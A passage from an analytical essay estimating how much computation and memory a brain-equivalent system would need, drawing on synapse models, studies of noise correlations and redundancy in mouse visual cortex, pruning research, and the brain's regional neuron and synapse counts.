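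In a simple model, each of N synapses is either strong or weak. Each new memory assigns every synapse one of these strengths at random, and each synapse adopts its assigned strength with probability q. After t further memories, the ratio of the first memory's signal to the noise from the others is about √N × q × (1 − q)^t. The memory counts as lost when this ratio falls below 1. With q = 0.5, a memory stored in 1e14 synapses is lost after only 22 more. Reducing q makes memories last longer but weaker from the start. The longest lifetime is √N/2.7 memories, reached at q = 2.7/√N. For 1e14 synapses that is about 3.7 million memories, but each starts out less than three times as strong as the noise, so even slight damage makes it unreadable.

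Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, propose a model synapse that changes quickly but retains memories for a long time. They compare it to a row of beakers connected by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength, and learning adds or removes liquid there. The liquid slowly evens out along the row, so the levels in later beakers follow the average of changes over longer and longer periods. If a brief run of new memories lowers the level in the first beaker, liquid flows back from the later ones and partly restores it.

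Each beaker is twice as large as the one before, and each tube is half as wide, so each step along the row is about four times as slow as the one before. The longest timescale of a row with m beakers is roughly 2^(2m+1) memories. With twelve beakers, this is about 34 million memories, or 64 years at one memory per minute.

In this arrangement, a memory's trace fades in proportion to 1/√t. A slower decay would need a much wider range of synaptic strengths. A synapse's strength is a sum of past changes, each scaled down according to its age, and the variance of that sum is proportional to the sum of the squared scale factors. With a 1/√t decay, the variance after a billion memories is only about 21 times that of a single change. If the trace faded as t^(−1/4), the variance would be more than 60,000 times that of a single change, and no synapse could vary that much.

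The table gives approximate lifetimes for different designs, measured in the number of later memories a trace survives. The last two rows omit constant factors. In the cascade model, an earlier design, synapses move between easily changed and stable states, and traces fade faster, in proportion to 1/t.

| Type of synapse | Lifetime with 10,000 synapses | Lifetime with 1e14 synapses |
|---|---|---|
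| Two strengths, q = 0.5 | 6 | 22 |
| Two strengths, best q (faint memories) | 37 | 3.7 million |
| Cascade model | 100 | 10 million |
| Row of beakers | 1,000 | 3e12 |

The column for 10,000 synapses is probably more relevant to the brain. No circuit reads all 1e14 synapses at once, and synapses on different neurons often receive nearly the same input, so Benna and Fusi say only the independent ones should count. In a fully connected network, the number of independent synapses roughly equals the number of neurons. With so few synapses, two-strength designs lose memories quickly, and hidden variables could make a practical difference.

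Simple synapses may perform better than the table suggests. Barrett and van Rossum (*Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, 2008) optimised the learning rules for synapses with a few discrete strengths and measured the total information stored instead of the lifetime of a memory. Below a critical number of synapses per neuron, which is comparable to the number in real brains, these synapses stored about as much as ones with continuous, unlimited strengths.

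*Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021) reports Lahiri and Ganguli's result that even with complex synapses, the memory lifetime can't exceed roughly √N times the number of internal states. The beakers gain so much because a few variables give a very large number of states. Twelve variables with 35 levels each have about 3e18 combinations.

### What hidden variables would cost

Benna and Fusi found that the slower variables need less precision, with only two levels for the slowest. If the number of levels falls evenly from 35 to 2 across twelve variables, the synapse needs about 46 bits, ten times the rat's 4.7. That raises the memory to about 580 terabytes for 1e14 synapses and 5,800 for 1e15. This may be an overestimate, since *Efficient Online Learning with Low Precision Synaptic Variables* describes digital versions that need only a small number of bits per synapse. Even 46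 bits is less than the 96 bits per weight that a common method uses to train artificial networks.

The extra computation depends on how often the synapse updates its variables. Moving liquid through one tube and rounding the new level takes about 10 operations, so a full update of twelve variables takes about 120. Doing this once per second for 1e15 synapses would take 1.2e17 operations per second, slightly more than Carlsmith's highest allowance for learning. But each variable changes four times as slowly as the one before it, so a program can update it a quarter as often, which reduces the total to about 1.3e16. A computer that ran the network without further learning could keep the strengths and drop the hidden variables.

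Some biological evidence supports hidden variables. Benna and Fusi cite work in which at least three variables were needed to explain experiments on single synapses. Their model also reproduces the finding that a long series of strengthening events makes a synapse harder to weaken. They proposed testing the model directly by strengthening and weakening one synapse at random about a thousand times and checking whether its strength loses its resemblance to earlier values as slowly as the model predicts.

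The model's performance collapses if strengthening and weakening are out of balance, and its calculations assume that memories are random and unrelated. A brain that stores related things together might need less protection against overwriting.

Benna and Fusi suggest that the variables could also be separate synapses, with the fast ones in or near the hippocampus, the slow ones in the cortex, and neural activity carrying information between them. The standard estimate already counts all of those synapses, so in that case hidden variables would add little to its figure for either memory or computation.

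## Redundant neurons and the limits of averaging

The standard estimate counts the inputs of every neuron, so it is too high if many neurons do the same job. A brain with unreliable neurons has an obvious reason to work this way. If 100 neurons estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent, most of the errors cancel, and the average is ten times as precise as one neuron's estimate. But neurons in the same area share many of their inputs, so they often err together, and averaging can't remove an error that all of them make. Neuroscientists call these shared trial-to-trial fluctuations noise correlations. The stronger they are, the sooner extra neurons stop making the average more precise.

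### Averaging neurons that err together

Suppose N neurons respond to the same stimulus, each with variance s², and the noise in every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is

s² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

If the correlation r between neurons is zero, the variance of their average shrinks towards zero as the number of neurons N grows. If r is above zero, the variance never falls below r × s², where s² is the variance of a single neuron. This is the variance you would get by averaging 1/r independent neurons. The table shows how many independent neurons would give the same variance as a correlated group.

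| Correlation between each pair | 100 neurons | 10,000 neurons | Any number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.06 | 14 | 16.6 | 16.7 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

At a correlation of 0.1, averaging 10,000 neurons reduces noise no more than averaging 10 independent ones, a limit that Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome pointed out in 1994. Mazurek and Shadlen (2002) simulated groups of cortical neurons with realistic correlations and found that the group's average kept much of the variability of a single cell, which limits how faithfully the cortex can pass on a rapidly changing signal.

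If neurons only averaged, a computer could replace those 10,000 neurons with 10 reliable units, and the estimate would fall a thousandfold. But an average weights every neuron equally, and a circuit that reads a group of neurons can give them different weights.

### Which correlations limit information

Linear Fisher information measures how well the best weighted sum of the neurons' responses can estimate a small change in the stimulus. It is the inverse of the estimate's variance, so quadrupling the information halves the typical error.

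Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1 and their noise correlation is 0.5. If a change in the stimulus raises both responses by 1, the shared noise looks just like the change, and the pair carries 1.33 units of information, compared with 2 for independent neurons. If the change raises one response by 1 and lowers the other by 1, subtracting one response from the other removes most of the shared noise, and the pair carries 4 units. Pairing a neuron that responds to the stimulus with one that doesn't gives 1.33 units instead of 1, because the second neuron's activity reveals part of the first's noise. The review *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (2021) describes how researchers came to see that correlations can be harmful, harmless or beneficial depending on their fine structure.

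Some shared noise can't be subtracted. Suppose the signal from the eye wobbles, so that a striped pattern tilted at 45° sometimes reaches the cortex looking like one at 46°. Every cortical neuron then responds as it would to a real pattern at 46°, and no weighting of the responses can reveal the mistake. This noise moves the population in exactly the direction in which a change in the stimulus would move it. Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, argued that only correlations of this kind stop information from growing as neurons are added. With them, the information is

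I = I0 / (1 + εI0)

Here I0 is the information the population would carry without these correlations, which grows as neurons are added. The strength of the correlations, ε, is the variance of the wobble in squared units of the stimulus, such as squared degrees. Taking the reciprocal of the formula gives 1/I = 1/I0 + ε. The variance of the best estimate is 1/I, which is the sum of a part that averaging can reduce, 1/I0, and a part that it can't, ε. The information therefore never exceeds 1/ε.

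For example, suppose a single neuron can estimate the tilt with a typical error of 10°, and the wobble is typically 1°. With 100 neurons, the error is about 1.4°, compared with 1° if the neurons were independent. With 10,000, it is still just over 1°, compared with 0.1°. Yet the wobble adds a correlation of only about 0.01 to each pair of neurons. Much larger harmless correlations can hide one this small, so Moreno-Bote and colleagues expected harmful correlations to be very hard to measure directly. They proposed looking instead at how these correlations affect the amount of information a decoder can extract.

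The original proof covered only certain patterns of noise. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) extended it to any noise pattern, provided that researchers sample larger and larger groups from one fixed population and the information rises towards a limit.

### What large recordings have found

Recent microscopes can follow thousands of neurons at once by detecting light from a protein that brightens when a cell spikes. The main studies have all used the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice, and their results conflict on whether information levels off as more neurons are added.

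In *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding* (2020), Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues recorded 1,031 to 2,191 cells in each of five mice as the mice watched moving stripes tilted 30° to the left or right of vertical. They then shuffled the order of the trials separately for each cell, which removes fluctuations shared between cells but leaves each cell's responses unchanged. Information about the tilt rose in proportion to the number of cells in the shuffled data, but levelled off at around 1,000 cells in the real data.

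The average correlation between pairs was 0.06. Under the averaging formula, any number of such neurons would be worth at most about 17 independent ones, but the true limit was much less severe. The largest pattern of shared noise was about ten times as strong as any other, but it did almost no harm because it lay nearly at right angles to the visual signal. A much weaker pattern, usually the third largest, caused the plateau. In another five mice, shown stripes tilted only 6° either way, the researchers estimated that V1 could just distinguish tilts of 2.4° to either side. Behavioural studies of mice suggest about 2.3°, though the researchers thought such close agreement was probably a coincidence.

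Information approaches its plateau gradually. On the curve that Rumyantsev and colleagues fitted, 800 to 1,500 cells provide two-thirds of the maximum information, and reaching 95% takes about 7,600 to 14,000.

Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded fewer cells, 273 to 386 at a time in four mice, but fitted the same kind of curve and extrapolated it. Information grew less than proportionally with the number of neurons, and a model with a limit on information fitted better than one without. They estimated that capturing 95% of the information about the direction of moving stripes requires tens of thousands of neurons, with 48,000 as a conservative figure. Mouse V1 has between 283,000 and 655,500 neurons.

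Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High-precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once and used their activity to distinguish tilts as little as 0.35° apart, almost 100 times finer than mice manage in behavioural tests. Marius Pachitariu, one of the researchers, suspects that other groups found a limit because they recorded too few neurons and used too few stimuli to measure such fine differences (Janelia, *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups*). Kafashan and colleagues attribute the different results to the microscopes. Recording more cells at once meant scanning each one about a tenth as often, which adds noise that is independent between cells, so it takes more neurons for information to level off.

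Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed the data from Stringer's group, which covered 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice, with about 1,000 trials per degree of tilt. They measured the strength of each pattern of shared noise and how closely it lined up with the signal. The strong patterns lined up most closely, which makes the code redundant, but the many weak ones overlapped with the signal enough for information to keep growing as neurons were added. In one mouse, information grew roughly as the square root of the number of neurons (N to the power 0.52).

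Moosavi and colleagues also explained how earlier work could have found a limit that wasn't there. Rumyantsev and colleagues had first reduced the activity to the five dimensions that best separated the stimuli. When Moosavi and colleagues applied this method to simulated neurons whose information has no limit, the estimated information still levelled off. A good fit to the saturating curve is also weak evidence of a limit, since such a curve can fit a limited range of data well even when the information keeps growing.

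Moosavi and colleagues' conclusion is also an extrapolation. It assumes that patterns measured in about 20,000 neurons continue in larger groups. Those patterns can't continue forever, because the retina supplies only a limited amount of information about the stimulus, so "unbounded" has to mean that the limit lies beyond the sizes they could examine. The two models already differ a lot at realistic sizes. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 neurons adds about 6% to the information in Kafashan and colleagues' model and about 43% in Moosavi and colleagues' model.

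The largest recording, by Manley and colleagues (2024), covered about a million neurons across the mouse cortex. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory wondered why evolution would produce a code that used so much energy to repeat itself. The team counted dimensions, meaning the separate patterns needed to describe the activity. If the neurons merely repeated a few signals, the count would soon stop rising as more neurons were included, but it kept growing. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* argues that dimensionality has a bound, and attributes at least part of the disagreement to methods.

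Finding many dimensions in neural activity is weaker evidence against redundancy than it seems. An animal's position on a circular track is a single number, but if each of 1,000 neurons fires only on its own short stretch of track, a standard analysis can find hundreds of dimensions in their activity. An article in The Transmitter makes the same point with an origami crane, which takes up three dimensions although it is folded from two-dimensional paper.

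| Study | Neurons recorded at once | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rumyantsev and colleagues | 1,031 to 2,191 in each of five mice | Plateau near 1,000 |
| Kafashan and colleagues | 273 to 386 in four mice | 95% of the information needs about 48,000 |
| Stringer and colleagues | Up to 50,000 | Threshold of 0.35° |
| Moosavi and colleagues | 17,631 to 21,469 in each of five mice | Growth slows but doesn't stop |
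| Manley and colleagues | About 1,000,000 | Dimensions keep increasing |

The dispute matters less than it might seem for the estimate of the brain's computation. If V1 kept only a random tenth of its neurons, the square-root rule implies that it would lose about 70% of its information about tilt. Its threshold would become 1.8 times as large, or about 2.3 times with the growth rate that Moosavi and colleagues get after correcting for bias. Both increases are small compared with the factor of nearly 100 by which Stringer's neurons outperformed the animal.

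That factor of 100 is hard to explain. Latham, Pouget and their colleagues reason that if the brain processes its input efficiently, the information in early stages should match the animal's performance. The mice may have been poorly motivated, or later stages may discard most of the information in V1. Stringer and colleagues concluded that the visual cortex did not contribute to variability in behaviour in their task, which points to the second explanation.

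### Whether redundant neurons can go

Repetition protects against damage. On the curve from Kafashan and colleagues, 480,000 neurons carry 99.5% of the maximum information, and a random half of them carries 99.0%. A computer with reliable parts or a backup copy doesn't need this protection, so the repetition is overhead. Some repetition also guards against noise inside each cell, and units without noise would need less of it. Doi and Lewicki (2014), in *A Simple Model of Optimal Population Coding for Sensory Systems*, worked out how much redundancy a population of noisy neurons should have, using the retina as their example.

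Better units can't remove noise that comes in from the senses. The visual cortex has many more neurons than the pathway that supplies it. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that the cortex therefore inherits the noise in its input along with the signal, which creates information-limiting correlations. As *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* puts it, the brain cannot have more information than it receives. A computer fed by the same eye would meet the same limit, with far fewer units.

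The cortex itself may add to the problem. *Internally generated population activity in cortical networks hinders information transmission* (Huang, Pouget and Doiron, 2022) found that activity arising inside model cortical networks can interfere with the signal. Kafashan and colleagues suspect that the brain loses information when it approximates calculations too hard to do exactly, and that this limits it more than the senses or noisy cells do. If so, a system with better approximations could do more than the brain with the same input.

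The extra neurons can still be useful, because a neuron that adds no information can make a computation possible. Suppose one neuron fires when a light is on and another when a sound is on, and the animal should respond to either one alone but not to both. No single cell that adds up these two inputs and compares the total with a threshold can do this. A third neuron that fires only when both of the others do adds no information, since the first two determine it completely. But with it, a cell that adds the first two signals and subtracts twice the third can respond correctly. Cortical neurons that look redundant may play a similar role, in which case a computer that left them out would have to do the same computation some other way.

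The neurons that matter also change with the task. For one pair of directions, Kafashan and colleagues recovered 90% of the information in their recorded group from the best 30% of its neurons. The same neurons gave only about 55% of the information about the next pair. When the researchers looked for the best neurons across all the pairs, they needed as many as if they had chosen at random. A computer could therefore leave out some of the group's neurons for any one task, but no fixed set of them for every task.

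Striped patterns probably make the visual cortex look more redundant than it is in daily life. When stripes fill much of the visual field, every patch of V1 that covers them responds to the same tilt. In an ordinary scene, each patch responds to a different edge, so the neurons in one patch can't replace those in another. Kafashan and colleagues don't expect the brain to need fewer neurons for natural scenes. Each scene activates a smaller share of the cells, but a wide range of scenes requires more of them overall.

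### Spare capacity and pruning

Extra neurons and synapses could also make learning easier, even if a trained brain could do without them. The clearest evidence comes from artificial networks. Engineers often train a network with many more weights than it will need once trained (over-parameterisation), then remove the least useful ones (pruning).

Frankle and Carbin found in 2019 that small image-recognition networks contained subnetworks with a fifth of the weights or fewer that could learn the task about as well as the full network. But finding a subnetwork required training the full network first, and the subnetwork then had to be trained from the starting weights it had in the full network. With new random starting weights, it learned more slowly and did worse.

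Large language models have a smaller share of redundant weights than small image networks. In 2023, Frantar and Alistarh showed that about half the weights of a large language model can be removed in one step, without retraining, with little loss of accuracy. Language models learn from much more data per weight than the image networks do, so it makes sense that fewer of their weights are redundant. By Forethought's rough count, a brain takes in very few data points per synapse, so by the same reasoning its spare capacity could be large.

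In 2025, Jin and colleagues gradually removed weights from language models during training. A good schedule began pruning a quarter of the way through and finished at three-quarters. The average number of weights over the whole of training, rather than the number left at the end, best predicted the final quality. The removed weights had therefore helped to produce the finished model. If brains are similar, their spare synapses are overhead for an adult who has stopped learning, but not during the thirty years of learning that Forethought counts.

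The comparison with pruning has limits. Adults have fewer synapses than young children because brains prune themselves, so the standard count of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses already leaves out part of the spare capacity. Pruning can also do damage that an average score hides. Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 that pruned image networks kept nearly the same overall accuracy but got much worse at a small set of unusual images. Similarly, a subset of V1 neurons that did well on one task did badly on the next.

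### How large a discount the evidence supports

The plateau near 1,000 cells is limited evidence of how few neurons a system could use, because 1,000 cells provided only about two-thirds of the maximum information, and that information concerned one simple choice. Surya Ganguli, one of the study's senior researchers, said in a Stanford University press release reprinted by Medical Xpress (2020) that a prosthesis for one of the senses might need to address only about 1,000 neuron-like elements. Mouse V1 has at least 283,000 neurons, nearly 300 times as many.

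The estimate of 48,000 neurons is a better basis, and V1 has 6 to 14 times that many. This ratio still overstates the redundancy, because stripes that cover part of the visual field don't activate all of V1. When Kafashan and colleagues counted only the neurons that could respond, they found between 1 and 10 times the number needed, so V1 may have none to spare. Noise in the recordings makes the estimate of 48,000 too high, but light leaking from neighbouring cells may make it too low.

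The evidence therefore supports dividing the number of neurons in the sensory cortex by 1 to 10, and about 3 is a reasonable middle value. The evidence is much weaker for the rest of the brain. Kafashan and colleagues mention recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that gave a similar number of required neurons, but those recordings covered only two directions of eye movement. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* found harmful correlations in another visual area while monkeys judged depth. The visual cortex evidence does not apply to the granule cells of the cerebellum, which make up most of the brain's neurons.

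Redundancy justifies reducing the number of neurons much more than the number of synapses on each one. Suppose a cell receives 10,000 inputs from a population like the one that Kafashan and colleagues studied. Even with ideal weights, it gets only about 80% of the information available. With 1,000 inputs it would get 28%. On the curve that Rumyantsev and colleagues fitted, it would get about 95% with 10,000 inputs and 57% to 71% with 1,000. A typical cortical neuron therefore doesn't have many more inputs than it can use. Cutting both the number of neurons and the inputs to each by a factor of 10, for a hundredfold reduction in synapses, would go well beyond the evidence.

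Lennie's firing rate and 1e15 synapses give 1.6e14 synaptic events per second. If the whole brain were as redundant as V1 is on the most generous reading, removing that redundancy would cut this tenfold, to 1.6e13. The middle value gives about 5e13. This saving partly overlaps with the fourfold saving from replacing unreliable synapses with fewer dependable ones, because a brain needs extra neurons partly to average out synaptic failures. Multiplying the two savings would count the overlap twice.

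## How much of the brain serves the senses and the body

Some neurons may do work that a system built only to think could skip, even if they don't duplicate the work of other neurons. The brain keeps the body upright, aims the eyes, and turns light and sound into signals that other regions can use. A system that reads and writes text does none of this, which is a reason to leave the neurons that do this work out of the estimate. How much this lowers the estimate depends on whether one counts neurons, synapses, synaptic events or energy, because brain regions differ greatly in how many connections each cell has.

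### Shares by region

Azevedo and colleagues produced the standard cell counts in 2009. They dissolved the brains of four men into a uniform suspension and counted the cell nuclei that carried a marker found in neurons. Of about 86 billion neurons per brain, 69 billion (80%) were in the cerebellum and 16 billion (19%) were in the cerebral cortex. The brainstem, thalamus and other deep structures, which include the centres that control breathing and heartbeat, held less than 1%.

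So four out of five neurons are in the cerebellum, which neuroscientists know mainly for coordinating movement. But nearly all of them are granule cells with about four inputs each, which adds up to only 2.8e11 synapses. The granule cells' axons end mostly on Purkinje cells. Humans have roughly 15 to 30 million Purkinje cells, and each receives something like 200,000 synapses from granule cells, for a total of 3e12 to 6e12. The cortex has 3.3e14 synapses by Lennie's figures, and about 1.5e14 by a direct microscope count by Pakkenberg and colleagues. The cerebellum therefore has about 1% to 4% of the synapses in the cerebellum and cortex combined. The figure of 200,000 comes mainly from rats, and human Purkinje cells are larger, but even five times as many synapses per cell would keep the cerebellum's share below a fifth.

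The cerebellum matters more in the standard estimate, which counts synaptic events. If granule cells fire 3 times per second, as Howarth and colleagues assumed for rats, their synapses on Purkinje cells receive 1e13 to 2e13 events per second. The cortex has about 5e13 at Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second. Nobody has measured the average firing rate of human granule cells, so this comparison is rough.

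| Measure | Cerebral cortex | Cerebellum |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 82%, including white matter | 10% |
| Neurons | 19% | 80% |
| Synapses (of the two together) | 96% to 99% | 1% to 4% |
| Synaptic events (of the two together) | 75% to 85% | 15% to 25% |
| Energy | Just under half, for grey matter alone | Roughly a tenth |

The boundary between sensing and thinking is harder to draw within the cortex. The primary areas, which receive the most direct signals from the senses or send commands towards the muscles, cover perhaps a tenth to a fifth of its surface. Including all areas that deal mainly with one sense or with movement raises the share to around half. The rest is association cortex, which combines information from several senses and is involved in memory, language and planning. On David Van Essen's maps, vision alone takes up about a quarter of the human cortex, compared with about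 half in macaques.

The prefrontal cortex, the part of association cortex that people most often connect with planning, has about as many neurons as the primary visual cortex, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). Each has around a billion, which is 6% of the neurons in the cortex and a little over 1% of those in the brain.

### People who lack a cerebellum or a hemisphere

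If the cerebellum served only the body, a person without one should move badly but think normally. A woman in China, described by Yu and colleagues in 2015, nearly fit that description. She went to hospital with dizziness at 24, and a scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not walked until she was seven, her speech had been unintelligible until about six, and she had never walked steadily or learned to run. As an adult she slurred her words slightly and had mild to moderate trouble coordinating her movements. She understood and used language, had married, and had a daughter. But the doctors noted a mild mental impairment, so lacking a cerebellum may have affected more than her movement.

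Doctors know of only about nine people who lived with no cerebellum at all, and these cases were found by chance. Someone with mild symptoms may never have a brain scan, and someone with severe symptoms may die before seeing a specialist. Older reports are also unreliable. Mitchell Glickstein reviewed them in 1994 and found that good records did not support claims of normal movement without a cerebellum.

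Damage in adulthood has clearer effects on thought. In 1998, Schmahmann and Sherman described patients with disease confined to the cerebellum. The patients had trouble with planning, abstract reasoning, finding words and judging spatial relations, and some became emotionally flat or behaved inappropriately. A brain that never had a cerebellum can develop other ways to do the work, but an adult brain already depends on it. These patients therefore show what the cerebellum does in an ordinary brain, while the woman in China is better evidence of what a brain could do without one.

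The same distinction applies to the cortex. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, usually in childhood. In 2019, Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had had this surgery between the ages of three months and eleven years. The patients had good language skills and could chat with the researchers like anyone else. Activity in the remaining hemisphere fell into the same networks as in people with both hemispheres, though the links between networks were stronger than usual. The operation typically leaves one hand weak and half the visual field blind, so the lasting losses are largely in movement and sensation.

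The six were unusually capable, which is partly why the researchers could study them. Larger follow-ups of children after the surgery found many with serious intellectual impairment, much of which predated the operation. Even successful cases have some deficits. Granovetter and colleagues reported in 2022 that people with one hemisphere recognised words and faces well above chance but less accurately than people with two. Adults who lose the left hemisphere, by contrast, usually lose most of their language permanently.

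The best of these cases show that about 8 billion cortical neurons, with the cerebellum still present, can support ordinary adult conversation and reasoning. That would justify halving the cortex if this happens before the brain learns. The cases do not show which half served the body, because the remaining hemisphere does the work of both.

### Ten bits per second

Another argument starts from how little people do with what they sense. Zheng and Meister measured behaviour in bits, counting only differences that matter to the task. For a typist, the choice of key counts, but the force of the keystroke and an occasional yawn do not. A fast typist produces 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

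The typist's fingers don't seem to limit the rate. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspected one for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 4.3e19 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits, and he took in about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5.

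The senses supply far more information than behaviour expresses. Zheng and Meister estimate that each colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. The optic nerve carries 100 million bits per second or less. They round the sensory input to 1e9 bits per second and the behaviour to 10, which gives a ratio of 1e8. They call this perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

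Zheng and Meister divide the brain into an "outer" and an "inner" part. The outer brain handles the senses and muscles through millions of parallel channels, which they think makes its large number of neurons understandable. The inner brain uses a few bits to choose what to do next, and they have no good explanation for why it needs billions of neurons. On this view, a thinking system without senses could leave out the outer brain, but it would still include the inner brain, whose size is unexplained.

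Zheng and Meister support the point with examples of small systems that do a lot. A realistic model of choosing between options needs only 2,000 neurons, and a fruit fly can fly, navigate, court and fight with fewer than 200,000. The human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. They reject noise and redundancy as explanations, partly because a small stroke in the visual cortex can blind a patch of the visual field. But such a stroke destroys all the neurons that serve the patch, so it doesn't show how many of them a person could lose and still see there.

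They also note that a cortical neuron firing a few times per second, at about 2 bits per spike, would carry roughly as much information as a person's entire behaviour. At Lennie's average firing rate for the human cortex, a neuron would carry only about 0.3 bits per second, so matching behaviour would take about 30 neurons, which hardly changes the puzzle.

Several replies dispute the number itself. The estimated rate of speech depends on the unit, and *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits per second for sounds and 13 for words. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 for pressing a key in response to a light to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, put the capacity for directing attention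 and choosing between competing responses at 3 to 4. These differences are small compared with a factor of 1e8.

Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, question whether the rate at which people process information has a fixed limit. They reasoned that the brain needs almost no processing to handle predictable input, so the rate should count only what the brain could not predict. When people followed a moving target, they used more information to correct their errors as the task got harder. People may therefore process as much information as the task warrants, which tests with simple choices would miss.

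The largest objection is that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, raised it in The New York Times (2024), saying that including these signals would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in high data rates, calculated that describing posture takes about 465 bits per second if 14 joint groups can each take 10 positions and are recorded 10 times per second.

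That figure is too high for a real body, because joints move together and rarely jump between positions in a tenth of a second. Much of the detail is also irrelevant to what the person is trying to do. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a typist's unrelated muscle twitch, which doesn't change the text. Still, these replies support the idea that the body accounts for much of the brain's traffic and conscious thought for little.

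None of this sets an upper limit on computation, because bits measure how much a choice narrows down the possibilities, while FLOPs measure the work of choosing well. A chess player with 32 legal moves who thinks for three minutes outputs 5 bits, or about 0.03 bits per second. A program that examines a million positions per second before making the same move also outputs 5 bits. The 2,000-neuron decision circuit is small because other neurons have already worked out the evidence for each option. So the low rate of behaviour can't justify dividing the brain's FLOP/s by anything like 1e8.

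The estimate is more useful for memory. A person who took in 10 bits per second without sleep for a hundred years would acquire about 3e10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister compare this with about 50 terabytes of synaptic capacity and conclude that the brain has room for very wasteful storage. Their calculation leaves out anything the brain learns that a person cannot report. They respond with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual system had to learn only that angles now covered 40 degrees instead of 180, which is about 2 bits. This is a weak test because it involves a single statistic about angles. Learning to walk on ice or recognise an accent may take many more bits, but nobody has measured how many.

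### Thought in sensory and motor circuits

There are good reasons to doubt that the sensory and motor regions can be left out, because thinking may use them too. Nervous systems first evolved to guide movement, and Zheng and Meister suggest that human thought reuses the same machinery to move through abstract ideas. Memory champions often memorize items by imagining walking through a familiar place and leaving each one at a spot along the way. In 2016, Constantinescu and colleagues taught people to connect symbols with drawings of birds whose necks and legs varied in length. When people imagined changing one bird into another, brain scans showed a six-fold pattern that also appears when people navigate real space.

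The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, but they probably don't all serve movement. Some of its compartments connect with the prefrontal cortex instead of the motor cortex. In 2011, Buckner and colleagues compared activity in the cerebellum and the cortex in 1,000 people and found that most of the human cerebellum is linked to association areas.

But activity in a region doesn't prove that the region is necessary for thought. People who are blind from birth, or whose muscles no longer work, can reason as well as anyone, and some people who report no mental images do demanding visual work. Blindness doesn't show that the visual cortex is unnecessary for thought, though, because this tissue takes on other work when it receives no visual input. In people born blind, it responds to language, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes errors in reading Braille. It seems to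 be fairly general-purpose, so it might be useful for thinking in a system that only thinks.

### What leaving parts out does to the estimate

A critic asked Jacob Cannell, who argues that the brain runs close to the physical limits of energy efficiency, how much of the computation he attributed to the brain is needed for cognition. Cannell replied that the answer depends largely on what is meant by cognition. He doubted that a system that does everything a brain does could use several orders of magnitude less energy, at least on conventional computers. He later clarified that his claim covers the kinds of computation that brains tend to learn, not tasks such as arithmetic, which a calculator does with far less energy than a person.

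The table applies the regional counts to three systems. The assumptions are Lennie's firing rate for the cortex, 3 spikes per second for granule cells, and 5 to 13 FLOPs to update a simple model neuron each millisecond.

| What the system keeps | Neurons | Synaptic events per second | FLOP/s to update the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex and cerebellum | 85 billion | 6e13 to 7e13 | 4e14 to 1.1e15 |
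| Cortex alone | 16 billion | 5e13 | 8e13 to 2e14 |
| Half the cortex | 8 billion | 2.7e13 | 4e13 to 1e14 |

Leaving out the cerebellum and half the cortex cuts synaptic events by a factor of about 2.5 and neuron updates by about 10. The saving in neuron updates is larger mostly because the calculation assumes every neuron is updated each millisecond. Granule cells have few inputs, so a program can update them only when a spike arrives. With four inputs at 10 spikes per second each, a granule cell needs 40 updates per second instead of 1,000, so this method gives most of the saving without leaving out any of the brain.

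For a system that deals only in text, a two- to threefold reduction seems reasonable, or a smaller one if thought relies heavily on the sensory cortex. Carlsmith's example of reviewing a paper for *Nature* fits the text-only case poorly, because the reviewer has to look at the figures. A system that does this must do at least part of the visual cortex's work, although models of the retina and visual cortex suggest that a computer may need fewer operations for it than estimates based on neurons imply.

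## Homeostasis, sleep and upkeep

Even the brain circuits that a thinking system would keep have to maintain themselves. Neurons adjust their synapses to hold their firing rates in a useful range, the brain sleeps for about a third of every day, and its cells constantly replace their parts. A computer could skip whatever is only maintenance. But some of this activity may be learning, which the computer would also have to do.

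### Why learning by correlation is unstable

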